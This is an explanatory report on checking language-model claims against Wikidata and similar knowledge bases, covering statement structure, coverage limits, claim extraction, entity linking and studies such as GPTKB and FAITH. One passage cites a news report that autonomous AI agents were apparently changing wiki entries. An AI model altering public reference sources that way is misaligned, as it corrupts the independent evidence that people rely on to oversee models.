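# Using structured knowledge bases such as Wikidata to check the claims of language models

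## Knowledge bases, and what it means to check a claim against one

A knowledge base stores facts as separate statements that a program can look up and a person can read. The best-known open example is Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia that anyone may consult, copy or edit. Checking a language model's text against a knowledge base means splitting the text into single factual claims ("Marie Curie was born in Warsaw"), finding the entries relevant to each claim, and reporting whether they agree with it.

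Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text by predicting what is likely to come next. Prediction alone does not separate true sentences from plausible false ones, and both appear in the same confident tone. Researchers call the false ones hallucinations. One remedy is to have a second model check the first, but people then have to trust the second model. Checking claims against a knowledge base might remove the need to trust another model.

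### How often models guess

Models have become far more knowledgeable without losing the habit of guessing. A test called AA-Omniscience measures both things separately. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version: 6,000 questions on 42 topics in law, health, business, software and other fields, each with one short, exact answer that only an expert would be likely to know. The models get no search tools. Their instructions tell them to answer only if confident, since declining is better than being wrong. The test's hallucination rate is then

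incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + declined).

In November 2026 this rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their maximum effort setting, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, which runs the test.

The 59% is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, not among all its answers. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59% means it gives wrong answers to about 24 of the other 40, and declines to answer or gives a partly correct answer to the remaining 16. At a rate of 4%, it would give fewer than two wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the current version of the test, lists the 4% rate for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second of all models for the share of questions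 it gets right, so knowing a lot evidently does not stop a model from guessing.

The rate probably overstates how often an ordinary user is misled, because expert questions without a search engine are harder than most of what people ask a chatbot. It does show that a leading model, told not to answer when unsure, still gave a wrong answer in more than half of the cases where it lacked the right one. Even this test, the standard measure of false statements, relies on a model's judgement. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and another language model grades the answers against reference answers.

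### One Wikidata statement, piece by piece

Wikidata gives each person, place, work or idea it covers its own page, called an item, with a permanent number. The novelist Douglas Adams is Q42. *Statements and qualifiers*, a Wiki Education training module for new editors, uses his page to show that a statement needs at least an item (Douglas Adams, Q42), a property ("educated at", P69) and a value (St John's College, Q691283). Computer scientists call this a triple and write it (Douglas Adams, educated at, St John's College). Checkers need the numbers because names are ambiguous. Wikidata has one item called "Elvis Presley" for the singer and another for his album of the same name, and a program has to decide which one a sentence is about before it can look anything up.

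Below the value come the qualifiers, which are further details attached to the statement: when Adams attended the college, what degree he earned, what subject he studied. Some are harmless extras. Others change what the statement means. Falquet and Aljalbout (2026), in *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers*, give the example of the actor George C. Scott's marriage, which in their notation comes out roughly as

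(George C. Scott, spouse, Colleen Dewhurst) [start time: 1960, end time: 1965].

This statement supports the claim that the two were married in 1963, but not the claim that they were married in 1966. A program that reads only the triple cannot tell those claims apart. Another of their examples is a German web address that is IBM's official website only for Germany. In the copy of Wikidata that they analysed, about 20% of statements had at least one qualifier, so a checker that ignores qualifiers risks such mistakes. Qualifiers also need careful reading, because only 148 of the 300 most important ones had a description that explained their use as qualifiers.

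Each statement also has a rank of preferred, normal (the default) or deprecated. Editors use "deprecated" for values known to be wrong, which stay on the page with a warning. Wikidata's guidance reserves "preferred" for the most current statement or the one that best reflects consensus, and a simple query returns normal values only where no preferred one exists. This is convenient for someone who wants a city's current population, but a checker may fail to match a true claim about the population in 2011 if the query returns only the latest figure.

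References record where the fact in a statement came from. Under Wikidata's guidance on sources, editors should cite reliable works such as university-level textbooks, using the property "stated in" for a source that has its own Wikidata item and "reference URL" for a web page. A statement should have at least one reference, but the software accepts statements without any.

The last part is the revision history, which doesn't appear on the page itself. It records the time of each edit, such as a change to a date of birth, and the account that made it. It also lets anyone restore an earlier version.

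In Wikidata's glossary, a "claim" is a property and value with any qualifiers, and it becomes part of a statement once references and a rank are added. This report uses "claim" only for something a model has asserted, and "statement" for what Wikidata holds. The glossary also lists two special values, "no value" and "unknown value". An editor can use "no value" to record that a person had no children, which is different from leaving the entry blank.

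### How big Wikidata is, and what its neighbours are

Wikidata went online in October 2012. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, hosts it, and the foundation's German sister organisation, Wikimedia Deutschland, does most of the development. By October 2026, Wikidata held more than 123 million entries, including properties and dictionary words as well as items. Around 24,000 volunteers add to it each month, according to Wikimedia Deutschland's *Toward Reliable Generative AIs* (2025). Falquet and Aljalbout counted 1.62 billion statements in the copy dated 1 January 2025.

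Those totals overstate how useful Wikidata is for checking claims. About a third of the items are records of scholarly articles, according to The Signpost (2026), the Wikipedia community's newspaper. In the counts that Falquet and Aljalbout publish, the property "cites work", which links one paper to another, accounts for 303 million statements, and another 149 million give an author's name as plain text. Together these two properties make up about 28% of all statements in Wikidata. Far fewer statements are useful for checking biographies. "Spouse", for example, has 831,000.

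Several other knowledge bases could serve instead of Wikidata. DBpedia extracts its facts automatically from Wikipedia articles, so a correction has to start in Wikipedia. YAGO, an academic project, takes much of its recent content from Wikidata and fits it into a stricter and tidier system of classes. Specialist bases cover one field in more depth and usually control who can edit them. FactGrid, for example, serves historians and runs on the same software as Wikidata. It requires an account for editing and had about 700 users in early 2026.

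### Supported, refuted, not settled

A check can end in one of three verdicts.

- **Supported:** the base contains a statement that matches the claim, including any date or place that limits it.
- **Refuted:** the base contains a statement that cannot be true if the claim is true.
- **Not settled:** the base contains neither.

Reaching a verdict of "refuted" is harder than it looks, because a knowledge base generally does not list what is false. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) defines a knowledge base as a finite set of positive statements. Its running example is a small base about Marie Curie that gives Warsaw as her birthplace and Poland as her citizenship. The base confirms that she was a Polish citizen, but it contains nothing about whether she was an Australian citizen.

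When a base lacks a fact, a program's answer depends on which assumption it makes. Under the closed-world assumption, anything missing from the base is false, so the answer is "no". This suits a company's list of its own employees. Under the open-world assumption, a missing fact may still be true, so the answer is "unknown". Large public bases use the open-world assumption, and the Marie Curie example shows why they have to. She also held Russian and French citizenship, but the small base omits both. A checker that made the closed-world assumption would wrongly mark "Marie Curie was a French citizen" as false.

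Refuting a claim therefore usually depends on a functional property, meaning one that has a single true value for each subject. A person has only one birthplace, so if the knowledge base gives Curie's as Warsaw, the claim that she was born in Berlin conflicts with it, and the checker can return "refuted". A person can have more than one citizenship, so a claim that differs from the citizenship listed in the base may still be true.

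The three verdicts describe how a claim compares with the knowledge base, not whether it is true or false. A "supported" claim agrees with the base but could still be false, because the base can be wrong.

### What makes a reference auditable

Someone who doubts a verdict should be able to trace it to evidence and dispute that evidence. A reference that allows this is auditable, and it has to meet five conditions.

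People must be able to inspect each entry in a knowledge base, however large it is. Google reported in 2020 that its Knowledge Graph held 500 billion facts, hundreds of times as many as Wikidata, but the company has published no official account of how the system works, and outsiders cannot examine how a given fact was added. Each entry should also name its source, so that readers can check the book or register it came from.

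Entries need two kinds of dates. Qualifiers such as "start time" show when a fact was true, while the revision history shows when the knowledge base contained it. An auditor may need both, for example to find out whether a checker was wrong last March or whether someone has edited the entry since.

A knowledge base needs a way to correct mistakes, and Wikidata does well here. Razniewski and colleagues decline to name a real entry with a gap in it, because whenever they did so in earlier publications, readers filled the gap and made the example obsolete.

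The last condition is that the same query should always return the same answer. A language model can fail this condition because its output may change with the wording of the question. A knowledge base meets it only if its contents stay fixed, and Wikidata changes throughout the day. A checker can solve this by using a snapshot, a dated copy that no one edits. Falquet and Aljalbout used one and published their scripts, so anyone with the same file can rerun their counts. But a snapshot starts going out of date the day it is made, so a checker cannot have both perfect repeatability and the latest facts.

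### From paths in a graph to the output of models

Checking facts against a knowledge base is an older idea than chatbots. A knowledge base is also called a knowledge graph, because it can be drawn with each item as a dot and each statement as a labelled line between two dots. Early checkers judged a candidate fact by the paths connecting its two items, and Ciampaglia and colleagues published an influential version in 2015. Suppose a graph does not state that Anne and Margot Frank were sisters, but does list both as children of Otto Frank. The path through Otto is evidence for the missing fact, and a person can read it. Qudus, Pokharel and colleagues, in *No Need to Be a Know-It-All*, credit such methods with speed and transparency, but use the same family to show their weakness. The Wikidata extract they present lacks the links from the parents to each other and to their children, so there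 is no path to find. Path-based methods return a likelihood, and much of this work aimed at cleaning up the graphs themselves. Once language models came into wide use, researchers applied the tools to text. Lavrinovics, Biswas and colleagues (2024) survey the first of these systems in *Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Hallucinations*. One of them, FLEEK, extracts triples from a passage and tests them against a knowledge graph or a web search. After the model answers, another system, KGR, extracts the claims, selects relevant facts from the graph, verifies the claims and corrects the answer. The survey found no method whose results suggested that the problem was solved.

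### The argument for using one in oversight

Put as plainly as possible, the case for checking models this way runs as follows:

1. The reference is independent of the model.
2. A person can trace each verdict to the entry and source behind it.
3. Looking a fact up is cheap, so the check can cover far more text than people could read.

If all of that holds, people can oversee the factual claims of a model without relying on another model's opinion.

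No single advocate makes the whole case in this form, though Wikimedia Deutschland comes closest. When it launched a search tool that lets AI systems draw on Wikidata, it argued that the data are verified, that users can trace a result to its sources, and that daily editing keeps the content more current than what a model absorbed in training. The organisation has an obvious interest in Wikidata's success, and its announcement contains no measurement of how many errors the tool prevents. The announcement is also mostly about giving a model facts before it answers, and mentions fact-checking only as one possible application. Doug Lenat and Gary Marcus also argued for traceability in their 2023 paper on Cyc, a knowledge base of hand-written facts and rules that Lenat had been building since the 1980s. In their view, a system that reasons from explicit knowledge can be trusted more because it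 can show each step and the source of each piece of knowledge.

Each premise has its critics, or at least its complications.

Independence matters because two sources that share their mistakes will agree when both are wrong. Language models learn from large collections of web text, which include Wikipedia and its sister projects. If a model picked up a false date from the same page that an editor used for Wikidata, the check will return "supported" even though the date is wrong. Language models may now also be influencing the reference sources. In October 2026, the German technology site WinFuture reported in *KI-Agenten außer Kontrolle* that the team behind Wikipedia had found signs of OpenAI's autonomous agents changing wiki entries. The report does not establish that any Wikidata statement changed, but it makes it harder to assume that the reference comes from people and only the claims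 come from machines.

The last step of the process is the easiest to trace, because anyone can rerun the final query and look at the result. Before that, the system has to pick the claim out of the text, decide which "Elvis Presley" it concerns and choose the right property, and many systems use a language model for these steps. KGR uses one in all five of its stages. Lavrinovics and colleagues doubt that such pipelines will prove robust and ask developers to report the error rate of each stage separately. Even small error rates matter, because five stages that are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, will all be right only about 77% of the time. A person can still catch a mistake by comparing the original sentence with the entry, but the check was supposed to save people that work.

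Few people would dispute that a single lookup costs little. Qudus and colleagues note that methods using only the graph run faster than those that search outside text. People disagree about which costs to count. The model calls that turn sentences into queries cost money, and so do the servers. The 24,000 people who volunteer each month also do work that the user doesn't pay for.

The argument also assumes that the entries are true, which its supporters do not always say. Lavrinovics and colleagues do state that knowledge graphs help on the assumption that their triples are factually correct. Razniewski and colleagues make the same assumption to simplify their analysis, but concede that real knowledge bases contain errors. Wikimedia Deutschland's word "verified" is too strong for Wikidata, which anyone can edit and which accepts statements with no reference. Checking a claim also requires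 that the base contain the relevant entries. The paths between members of the Frank family were missing, even though the family is among the best documented of the twentieth century.

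## Which claims a knowledge base can settle

Even a knowledge base with no errors would leave many of a model's claims unjudged, because it has no entry for the subject or cannot express what the claim asserts. Someone building a check should therefore split the model's answer into single claims and, before judging any of them, ask whether each fits a triple, whether its subject has an entry, and whether that entry has a value for the property in question. Only claims that pass all three tests can be marked "supported" or "refuted", so their share of the total is the upper limit on coverage.

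### Splitting an answer into claims

Suppose a chatbot writes that Marie Curie, a native of Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes and inspired generations of scientists. The sentence gives her birthplace and the number of prizes she won, and it praises her influence. A checker has to assess these parts separately, because a single verdict on the whole sentence would not show which part was wrong.

A language model usually splits the answer into claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes a method called Claimify, in which the model works through an answer sentence by sentence. It first removes whatever nobody could verify. If the answer describes a neutron star spinning at "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, the model removes "mind blowing" and keeps the number. The model then looks for ambiguity. A sentence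 that credits two companies with advances in two fields may mean that each company advanced both fields, or that each advanced one. If the context doesn't show which reading is right, Claimify drops the sentence. It rewrites the remaining sentences as short claims that make sense on their own.

Their test used 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot. Human annotators judged that 63% of the sentences contained a factual claim. The rest were mostly advice, opinion, speculation, interpretation or statements too general to test. The proportion depends heavily on the kind of text. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that GPT-4's responses averaged 2.08 verifiable claims per sentence in biographies, 0.92 in replies to prompts that ChatGPT users had shared, and 0.03 in short stories.

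It is less clear how finely to split a sentence. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" obviously contains a claim about each state, but Metropolitansky and Larson point out that one could keep splitting until reaching "California exists". With a knowledge base, a natural place to stop is a claim the size of one statement, including its qualifiers. Extractors built for web search often split further. Song and colleagues show an earlier one, SAFE, turning a remark about Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum, into four overlapping claims, starting with the claim that Longwood House is a place. Claims like that are easy to support, so they raise the coverage figure without exposing any errors.

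The number of claims found in a text depends heavily on the extractor. *WildClaims* (Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2025) ran two extractors over the same 7,587 ChatGPT replies, and one produced 31,108 claims while the other produced 90,797. A coverage figure therefore means little without the name of the extractor.

Splitting can also remove the context that shows whom a claim is about. Metropolitansky and Larson cite a sentence that calls Stephen Miller, an adviser to President Trump, the architect of the president's immigration policies. Shortened to "Miller has been described as an architect", it matches a different Miller, who designs buildings. Missing context can considerably change the results of a check. In *GPTKB 2.0* (2026), Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski had an automated judge check triples written by GPT-5.1. The judge rated 92.8% of the triples true and 0.5% false when it was given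 a description of each subject, but 80.0% true and 7.7% false when it was not.

### Claims that do not fit a triple

Some claims fail the first test because nobody could verify them. Others are factual, and a historian or an engineer could investigate them, but no single statement in a knowledge base contains the answer. In the table below, the example of a cause comes from Song and colleagues, and the examples of judgement, prediction and advice come from Metropolitansky and Larson.

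| Kind of claim | Example | Why one lookup does not settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for when to impeach | The base can record the impeachment, but not the argument that links it to later practice |
| Comparison | The Danube is longer than the Rhine | The answer needs two values and a calculation |
| Judgement | Basketball is a fun, dynamic game | There is no true value to record |
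| Prediction | A new therapy could revolutionise transplants | Nothing has happened yet |
| Advice | Take public transport instead of a taxi | The sentence recommends something and asserts nothing |
| Very recent event | A minister resigned this morning | The entry, or the snapshot, is older than the event |

The boundaries are not sharp. Wikidata has a property for a person's cause of death, so some simple causal claims do fit. A program can compare the two rivers by fetching both lengths, although "the longest river in Europe" is harder because it requires a complete list. The minister's resignation would fit a triple, but an outdated entry might lead the checker to refute the claim.

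### Coverage as a product of three shares

The three tests combine into a simple formula:

coverage = share of claims that fit a triple × share of those whose subject has an entry × share of those with the property filled in

Each share counts only the claims that passed the test before it. Multiplying a general figure for how many subjects Wikidata includes by a general figure for how complete it is can give the wrong result, because the two figures are not independent. Well-known subjects tend to have both an entry and a full one.

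Here is an example in which all the inputs are illustrative. A chatbot's answers contain 200 claims.

- 60% fit a triple, which leaves 120.
- 70% of those concern a subject with an entry, which leaves 84.
- 50% of those concern a property that the entry fills in, which leaves 42.

Coverage is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21, or 21%, so the knowledge base cannot settle about four in five claims. The 21% is an upper limit, because a different value in the entry refutes a claim only if the property is functional, meaning that it can have only one value. If ten of the 42 covered claims differ from the entry on a property that can have several values, such as occupation, coverage falls to 16%.

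Under this formula, adding a second knowledge base that raises the share of subjects with an entry from 70% to 90% would bring coverage to 27%. Giving every subject an entry would only bring it to 30%, because 40% of the claims don't fit a triple.

Anyone who plans to rely on such a check can measure the shares by drawing 200 claims at random from their own system's output and sorting them by hand. If coverage is about 20%, the margin of error is around six percentage points either way, and somewhat more if many of the claims come from the same few answers.

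### What GPT models write when asked for everything they know

The largest body of evidence concerns the second share, the subjects. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) set out to record a model's factual knowledge without deciding in advance what to ask about. They began by asking GPT-4o-mini for triples about the American engineer Vannevar Bush. Their program then asked about the other named things in those triples, such as MIT, then about the named things in the new answers, and so on. The crawl stopped after ten layers, counting Bush as the first. The program asked about 5.8 million subjects and got triples for 2.9 million of them. The resulting knowledge base, GPTKB, contains what the model asserts, whether true or not.

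Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*, repeated the exercise with GPT-4.1 for about $14,000. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, built a third version with GPT-5.1 and took more care to merge duplicates and separate namesakes. For all three versions, the researchers checked whether samples of the subjects appeared in Wikidata. They also ran web searches and had a language model judge whether the results confirmed that a subject existed and that a triple was true.

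| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38 million |
| Subjects with a Wikidata entry | 37% | 43% | 63% |
| Subjects verified on the web | 74% | 85% | 92% |
| Triples judged true | 31% | 75.5% | 93% |

GPT-4o-mini's 31% is low partly because the judge labeled another 61% of its triples "plausible". It labeled only 7% false. For GPT-4.1, it labeled 5% plausible and 19.5% false.

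Comparing the third and fourth rows shows the gaps in Wikidata's coverage. For both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, roughly four in ten subjects could be confirmed as real by a web search but had no Wikidata entry. For GPT-5.1, it was about a third. A Wikidata lookup returns nothing for these subjects, even if the model's claims about them are accurate.

These percentages depend a lot on how the researchers drew their samples. The later layers of a crawl contain many more subjects than the early ones, and those subjects are less famous. In GPT-4o-mini's first five layers, 78% of subjects had a Wikidata entry. By the tenth layer, just over 20% did, although about 70% could still be verified on the web. The overall 37% is a weighted average across the layers. When Hu and colleagues instead drew 2,000 subjects at random from the whole collection, 24% had an entry with exactly the same name and another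 6.5% had one with a similar name.

For GPT-4.1, *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) samples 100 subjects and 100 triples from each layer and averages the results across layers to get 43%. A small early layer full of celebrities therefore counts as much as any other layer. The GPT-5.1 figure comes from a simple random sample of a smaller crawl. So the rise from 37% to 63% across the table is not evidence that Wikidata now covers more of what models say.

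These figures also don't measure how well Wikidata covers everyday chatbot answers. They include subjects ten steps removed from Vannevar Bush, which few people ask a chatbot about. The models were told to answer in triples, so every claim automatically passed the first test, even when it fit the form badly. GPT-5.1 produced the triple (Chemnitz, distanceToDresden, 75km), which puts a second city in the property name. GPT-4o-mini wrote 342,000 triples about "historical significance" and 24,000 about hobbies, and Wikidata had no property for either. Even when a subject has an entry, some claims may have no match. Bush is in Wikidata, but more than ten of the 41 triples about him had no counterpart there. One of these credited him with inventing the concept of hypertext, and another was off by one on his number of children.

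A related project, in which models wrote encyclopedia articles instead of triples, shows the same decline with distance from the starting point. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) reports an audit of 20,092 claims about 2,010 subjects, in which the share confirmed as true fell from 94% near the start to 56% further out. The share found false stayed below 2%, and the rest were unverifiable. The paper concludes that outside evidence runs out for obscure subjects and that the model does not assert more falsehoods about them. That may be right, but the audit cannot establish it, because a false claim about an obscure subject would also end up as unverifiable.

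### Evidence from real conversations

Two studies come closer to ordinary use. Both start from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations between users and ChatGPT.

*WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) collected 7,917 names that users had mentioned, from Nigeria and Crohn's disease to a driving school and a brand of energy drink. For 52% of them, the web pages that the researchers gathered from Google's top ten results included no Wikipedia page. Wikidata also has items for many things without a Wikipedia article, so the share with a Wikidata entry is probably higher than 48%. But the researchers had discarded names with several meanings and names for which they found no usable web page, both of which would be harder to look up. The 70% in the worked example above is a guess between that 48% and the 78% for the early layers of GPTKB.

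Joko and colleagues classified what users asked ChatGPT for in a sample of 3,000 English conversations that excluded mathematics and programming. Only 33.5% of the requests explicitly sought information, while 19% were for creative writing and 16% for editing. The writing and editing conversations also contain factual claims. For example, one user asked for a fake lawsuit over a punch in an Ontario park, and ChatGPT's draft relied on a "Torture Act" that does not exist. Wikidata would not help much here, because a missing entry would not show that the act does not exist.

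The researchers also judged by hand whether 200 of the extracted claims were worth checking. They found that 40% were for the extractor that produced fewer claims, and 64% for the one that produced more, which Song and colleagues had designed to pick out only verifiable claims.

Neither study looked up its claims in Wikidata, so neither measured how many claims in everyday answers Wikidata can settle. A study by Song and colleagues gives a rough upper limit. They had people compare 320 claims from various kinds of text with up to ten Google results each. The results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted 3%. The other 42% stayed undecided, often because no result mentioned some part of the claim or confirmed how its parts were connected. Wikidata contains far less than the web, so it can very likely settle less than 58% of the claims in similar text, and probably much less.

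Models may also make most of their mistakes on subjects that have no entry. Zhao and colleagues tested 15 models from 2024 and found that they consistently made more errors about subjects without a Wikipedia page. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy also declined in the later layers of its crawl. Ghosh and colleagues found no such decline for GPT-4.1. About 75% of its triples were true in both early and late layers, even though the share of subjects in Wikidata fell. These results are hard to reconcile fully because the studies used different models and tasks. But Hu and colleagues expected in 2024 that larger models would still make false statements, only about more obscure subjects. If they are right, each new model will make fewer errors overall, but a lookup will be able to catch a smaller share of them.

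### The errors a lookup can catch

The kind of error matters as well as its location, and the GPTKB work is more encouraging on this point. Ghosh and colleagues checked random triples from GPT-4.1's collection by hand until they had 50 that they could not verify as correct, then worked out what was wrong with each.

In 32 of the 50 errors (64%), the value was wrong, though usually closely related to the right one. For example, GPT-4.1 named William McKinley as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district. McKinley died in 1901 and had represented Ohio's 17th district. In nine other triples, the subject was non-existent, ambiguous or very obscure. The last nine had a dubious property, such as a television series whose "method" was its number in the film database IMDb. These nine are probably weak evidence about the model, because they seem to come from the program that merged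 similar property names afterwards. Without them, wrong values account for 32 of 41 errors (78%).

A knowledge base is most useful when a model gives a wrong value for a real subject. A checker can look up the subject by name, the property is a common one, and the entry gives the correct value to compare with the model's. A human reader could easily miss such an error because the wrong value sounds plausible and is related to the correct one.

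But Wikidata can check a value only if it has an entry for the subject. If the wrong values are spread across subjects in the same way as everything else GPT-4.1 wrote, about 43% of them concern something in Wikidata. Wikidata could then check roughly 28% of the unverifiable triples (0.64 × 0.43), minus those whose entry lacks the property. This estimate is rough, since the 64% comes from only 50 triples and could alone be off by 13 points in either direction. The share should be higher for a chatbot that mostly gets questions about well-known people and places.

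### Specialist knowledge bases

If too few subjects have an entry, a knowledge base that concentrates on a single field can help. Medicine has some of the best, including the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which combines more than 200 medical vocabularies into 3.4 million concepts with over 23 million relationships between them. It has less than 3% as many concepts as Wikidata has entries, but nearly all of them are about diseases, drugs, symptoms and the like.

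*Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes FAITH, a checker built on UMLS. GPT-4o first extracts claims from a medical answer, such as that a dry cough is a symptom of bronchiectasis. The checker then matches the names in each claim to UMLS concepts. Synonyms help a great deal at this stage, because the British "haemoptysis" and the American "hemoptysis" lead to the same concept. Finally, the checker finds the shortest path between the two concepts and scores the claim by the path's length and the meaning of the relationships along it.

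Like the early path-based checkers, FAITH can score claims for which the base has no direct statement, which makes the third test less strict. But a score doesn't establish whether a claim is true or false, and a reader who wants to know why a claim scored low has to interpret a path instead of reading one statement.

If a name in a claim matches nothing in UMLS, the checker labels the claim "unverifiable" and leaves it out. Zhou and colleagues defend this as the cautious choice, which it is for a single claim, and they name the knowledge base's coverage as a limitation. But the main text of their paper does not give the share of claims left out this way, so readers cannot tell from the agreement between FAITH's scores and clinicians' ratings how much of a typical answer the checker examined.

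The omission also affects individual scores. FAITH's score for an answer is the average over the claims it could score. If an answer makes ten claims and seven mention something UMLS lacks, its score is the average over the other three. The score alone doesn't show that seven claims were left out, and a dangerous claim among them would not affect it.

Real patients' questions may also be harder to cover than the test questions. Three of the four question sets in the main experiments were multiple-choice, and exam questions tend to name conditions in standard terms. A worried parent might ask about "coughing up blood" and what to do next. Much of a good reply to that is advice, which fails the first test in any knowledge base. A safe dose depends on age, weight and other medicines, which is more than one triple can hold.

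A specialist base also can't check claims outside its field. UMLS can't confirm who runs a hospital or when it opened. A single answer may well cover more than one field, as when an answer about a new drug mentions the company that makes it. A system that handles such answers would need to send each claim to the specialist base that covers it, or to Wikidata if none does. It should also show how many claims it checked beside the result. A doctor who sees "Three of ten claims checked, all three supported" can tell that the other seven are unchecked and has a reason to read them.

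## From a sentence to a query and a verdict

When a claim has passed the three tests, a program still has to turn it into a lookup. Take the sentence "Angela Merkel was chancellor of Germany from 2005 to 2021". Checking it against Wikidata takes seven steps:

1. Extract a triple from the sentence.
2. Link each name to an entry.
3. Choose the property.
4. Carry the dates over as qualifiers.
5. Query the knowledge base.
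6. Compare the values.
7. Record the evidence.

The sentence is true. Merkel became chancellor on 22 November 2005, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *A woman chancellor* (2005), and left office on 8 December 2021, according to the Council of Women World Leaders' *Angela Merkel*. A checker should support this sentence and refute the same sentence with 2018 as the end year. A model could easily give 2018, because Merkel stepped down as leader of her party, the CDU, that year.

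### Extracting the triple

For the true sentence, the extractor should return

(Angela Merkel, was, chancellor of Germany) [from: 2005, to: 2021].

A hand-written rule could do this by matching the pattern "[person] was [office] from [year] to [year]". Rules give the same result every time, and anyone can read them to see why they failed. But they miss most other ways of expressing the fact, such as "Merkel led Germany for 16 years before Olaf Scholz took over". Rules work best on text that already has a regular form. *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán and Puente, 2026) had GPT-4.1 write its knowledge as facts in the programming language Prolog. A program then only had to pick out the facts with certain relations, such as "written by" or "born in".

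Chatbots mostly write ordinary prose, so many checkers use a language model for extraction. In *KEA Explain*, Haskins and Adams (2025) have a model list the people, places and things in a text, replace words like "he" with the right name, and state how the names are related. A model can handle varied wording, but it can lose the dates. Haskins and Adams instruct the model to skip less important details, and one of the examples in their prompt makes "will simulcast in 2016" the name of a relationship between a television network and a series. If the model treated Merkel's years that way, they would become part of a label that matches nothing in Wikidata. An extractor should therefore have separate fields for start and end dates.

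### Linking the names to entries

Next, the program needs the Wikidata numbers for both names. Merkel is Q567, and her office, "Federal Chancellor of Germany", is Q4970706. NYU Abu Dhabi's page *Federal Chancellor of Germany*, in a separate knowledge base, links to the Wikidata item and lists "Chancellor of Germany" as another name for the office. That page has its own number, Q27078, because item numbers are valid only within one knowledge base.

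A language model should not supply these numbers from memory. GPTKB, the collection of triples that Hu and colleagues drew from GPT models, has a page for *Q92934*, for example, a number that the crawl reached from a page about a protein. When asked about the number, the model produced a biography of Angela Merkel. The biography has the correct dates for her time as chancellor, but under properties such as "start_time_(Chancellor_of_Germany)", which Wikidata does not have. Under "position held", it lists "Prime Minister of the United Kingdom" and omits the chancellorship. A checker that looked only at "position held" would find the false claim about Britain but miss that the biography correctly describes her as chancellor of Germany.

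The simplest way to find the right number is to send the name to Wikidata's keyword search and take the top result. This requires no training, and anyone can repeat the search. But it ignores the rest of the sentence, so it can pick the wrong item even for famous subjects. Garrido-Merchán and Puente used this method to check 76 facts that GPT-4.1 had written about William Shakespeare, Jane Austen, Karl Marx and the Second World War. The program confirmed 36 (47%). It could not find 13 in Wikidata, and one used a relation that it could not handle. The remaining 26 appeared to contradict Wikidata, but the researchers inspected them by hand and found that 24 were linking errors. For "Hamlet", for example, the search returned the 1948 film instead of the play, so the program rejected Shakespeare as the author.

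Counting those 24 facts as correct gives 60 out of 62, or 96.8%, which the paper calls the "corrected accuracy". This may be a fair estimate of GPT-4.1's accuracy on the facts that the program could look up. But the checker performed poorly, because 24 of the 26 facts it flagged were false alarms, and a person had to find them.

The program confirmed 20 of 21 birth and death years, but only 9 of 18 facts about who wrote what. (The paper's breakdown adds up to 67 facts instead of 76, so these counts are approximate.) The program has to link only the person to check a birth year, but to check authorship it also has to link a title, which a book often shares with films and later editions. The Merkel sentence also needs two links, although few other things share her name.

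Darari, Ongris and colleagues, in *Leveraging Knowledge Graphs to Mitigate Counting Hallucinations*, measured more directly how much linking errors reduce accuracy. They asked 1,000 questions such as how many children a person has, and took the correct answers from Wikidata. The program either had to find the right entry or received it from the researchers, and a language model then answered from the entry's statements. With DeepSeek-V3, accuracy was 77.6% when the program found the entry and 99.1% when it received the correct one, so roughly one question in five failed because the program had the wrong entry or none. With the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy was 62.7% and 98.6%, so about a third of the questions failed this way. Both models relied on the same Wikidata search, so the extra failures probably came from how the smaller model picked the name out of the question.

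A trained linker can do better because it also uses the surrounding words. In "Hamlet, first performed around 1600", the date rules out the film. Garrido-Merchán and Puente suggest two such linkers, BLINK and REL, for future versions of their checker. But a linker still has to find the entry. KEA Explain uses the ready-made spaCy Entity Linker. Haskins and Adams suspect that failures to retrieve niche entries cause many of KEA Explain's false alarms.

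The other option is vector search. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A search can then find an entry even if it shares no words with the query. The best-known version for Wikidata comes from Wikimedia Deutschland.

### The Wikidata Embedding Project

Wikimedia Deutschland began the Wikidata Embedding Project in September 2024 with the companies Jina AI and DataStax, and opened it to the public in October 2025. The software writes out each item's name, description, alternative names and statements as text, and Jina AI's model turns the text into vectors.

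For linking, Wikidata's *Vector Database* recommends using a keyword search to list candidates, then picking the one whose vector is closest to that of the sentence. Searching all the vectors at once is less reliable, because a sentence that mentions Merkel may be mostly about something else, such as the euro. The combined method can still fail, because a sentence about Shakespeare's *Hamlet* resembles the entry for the play but probably also the entry for a film of the play.

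The project's general search runs a keyword search and a vector search side by side and merges the results. With one list from each, an item's score is

1 ÷ (60 + rank in the keyword list) + 1 ÷ (60 + rank in the vector list).

The formula favours items that both methods find. An item that comes tenth in both lists scores 0.029, while an item that comes first in one list and is missing from the other scores 0.016.

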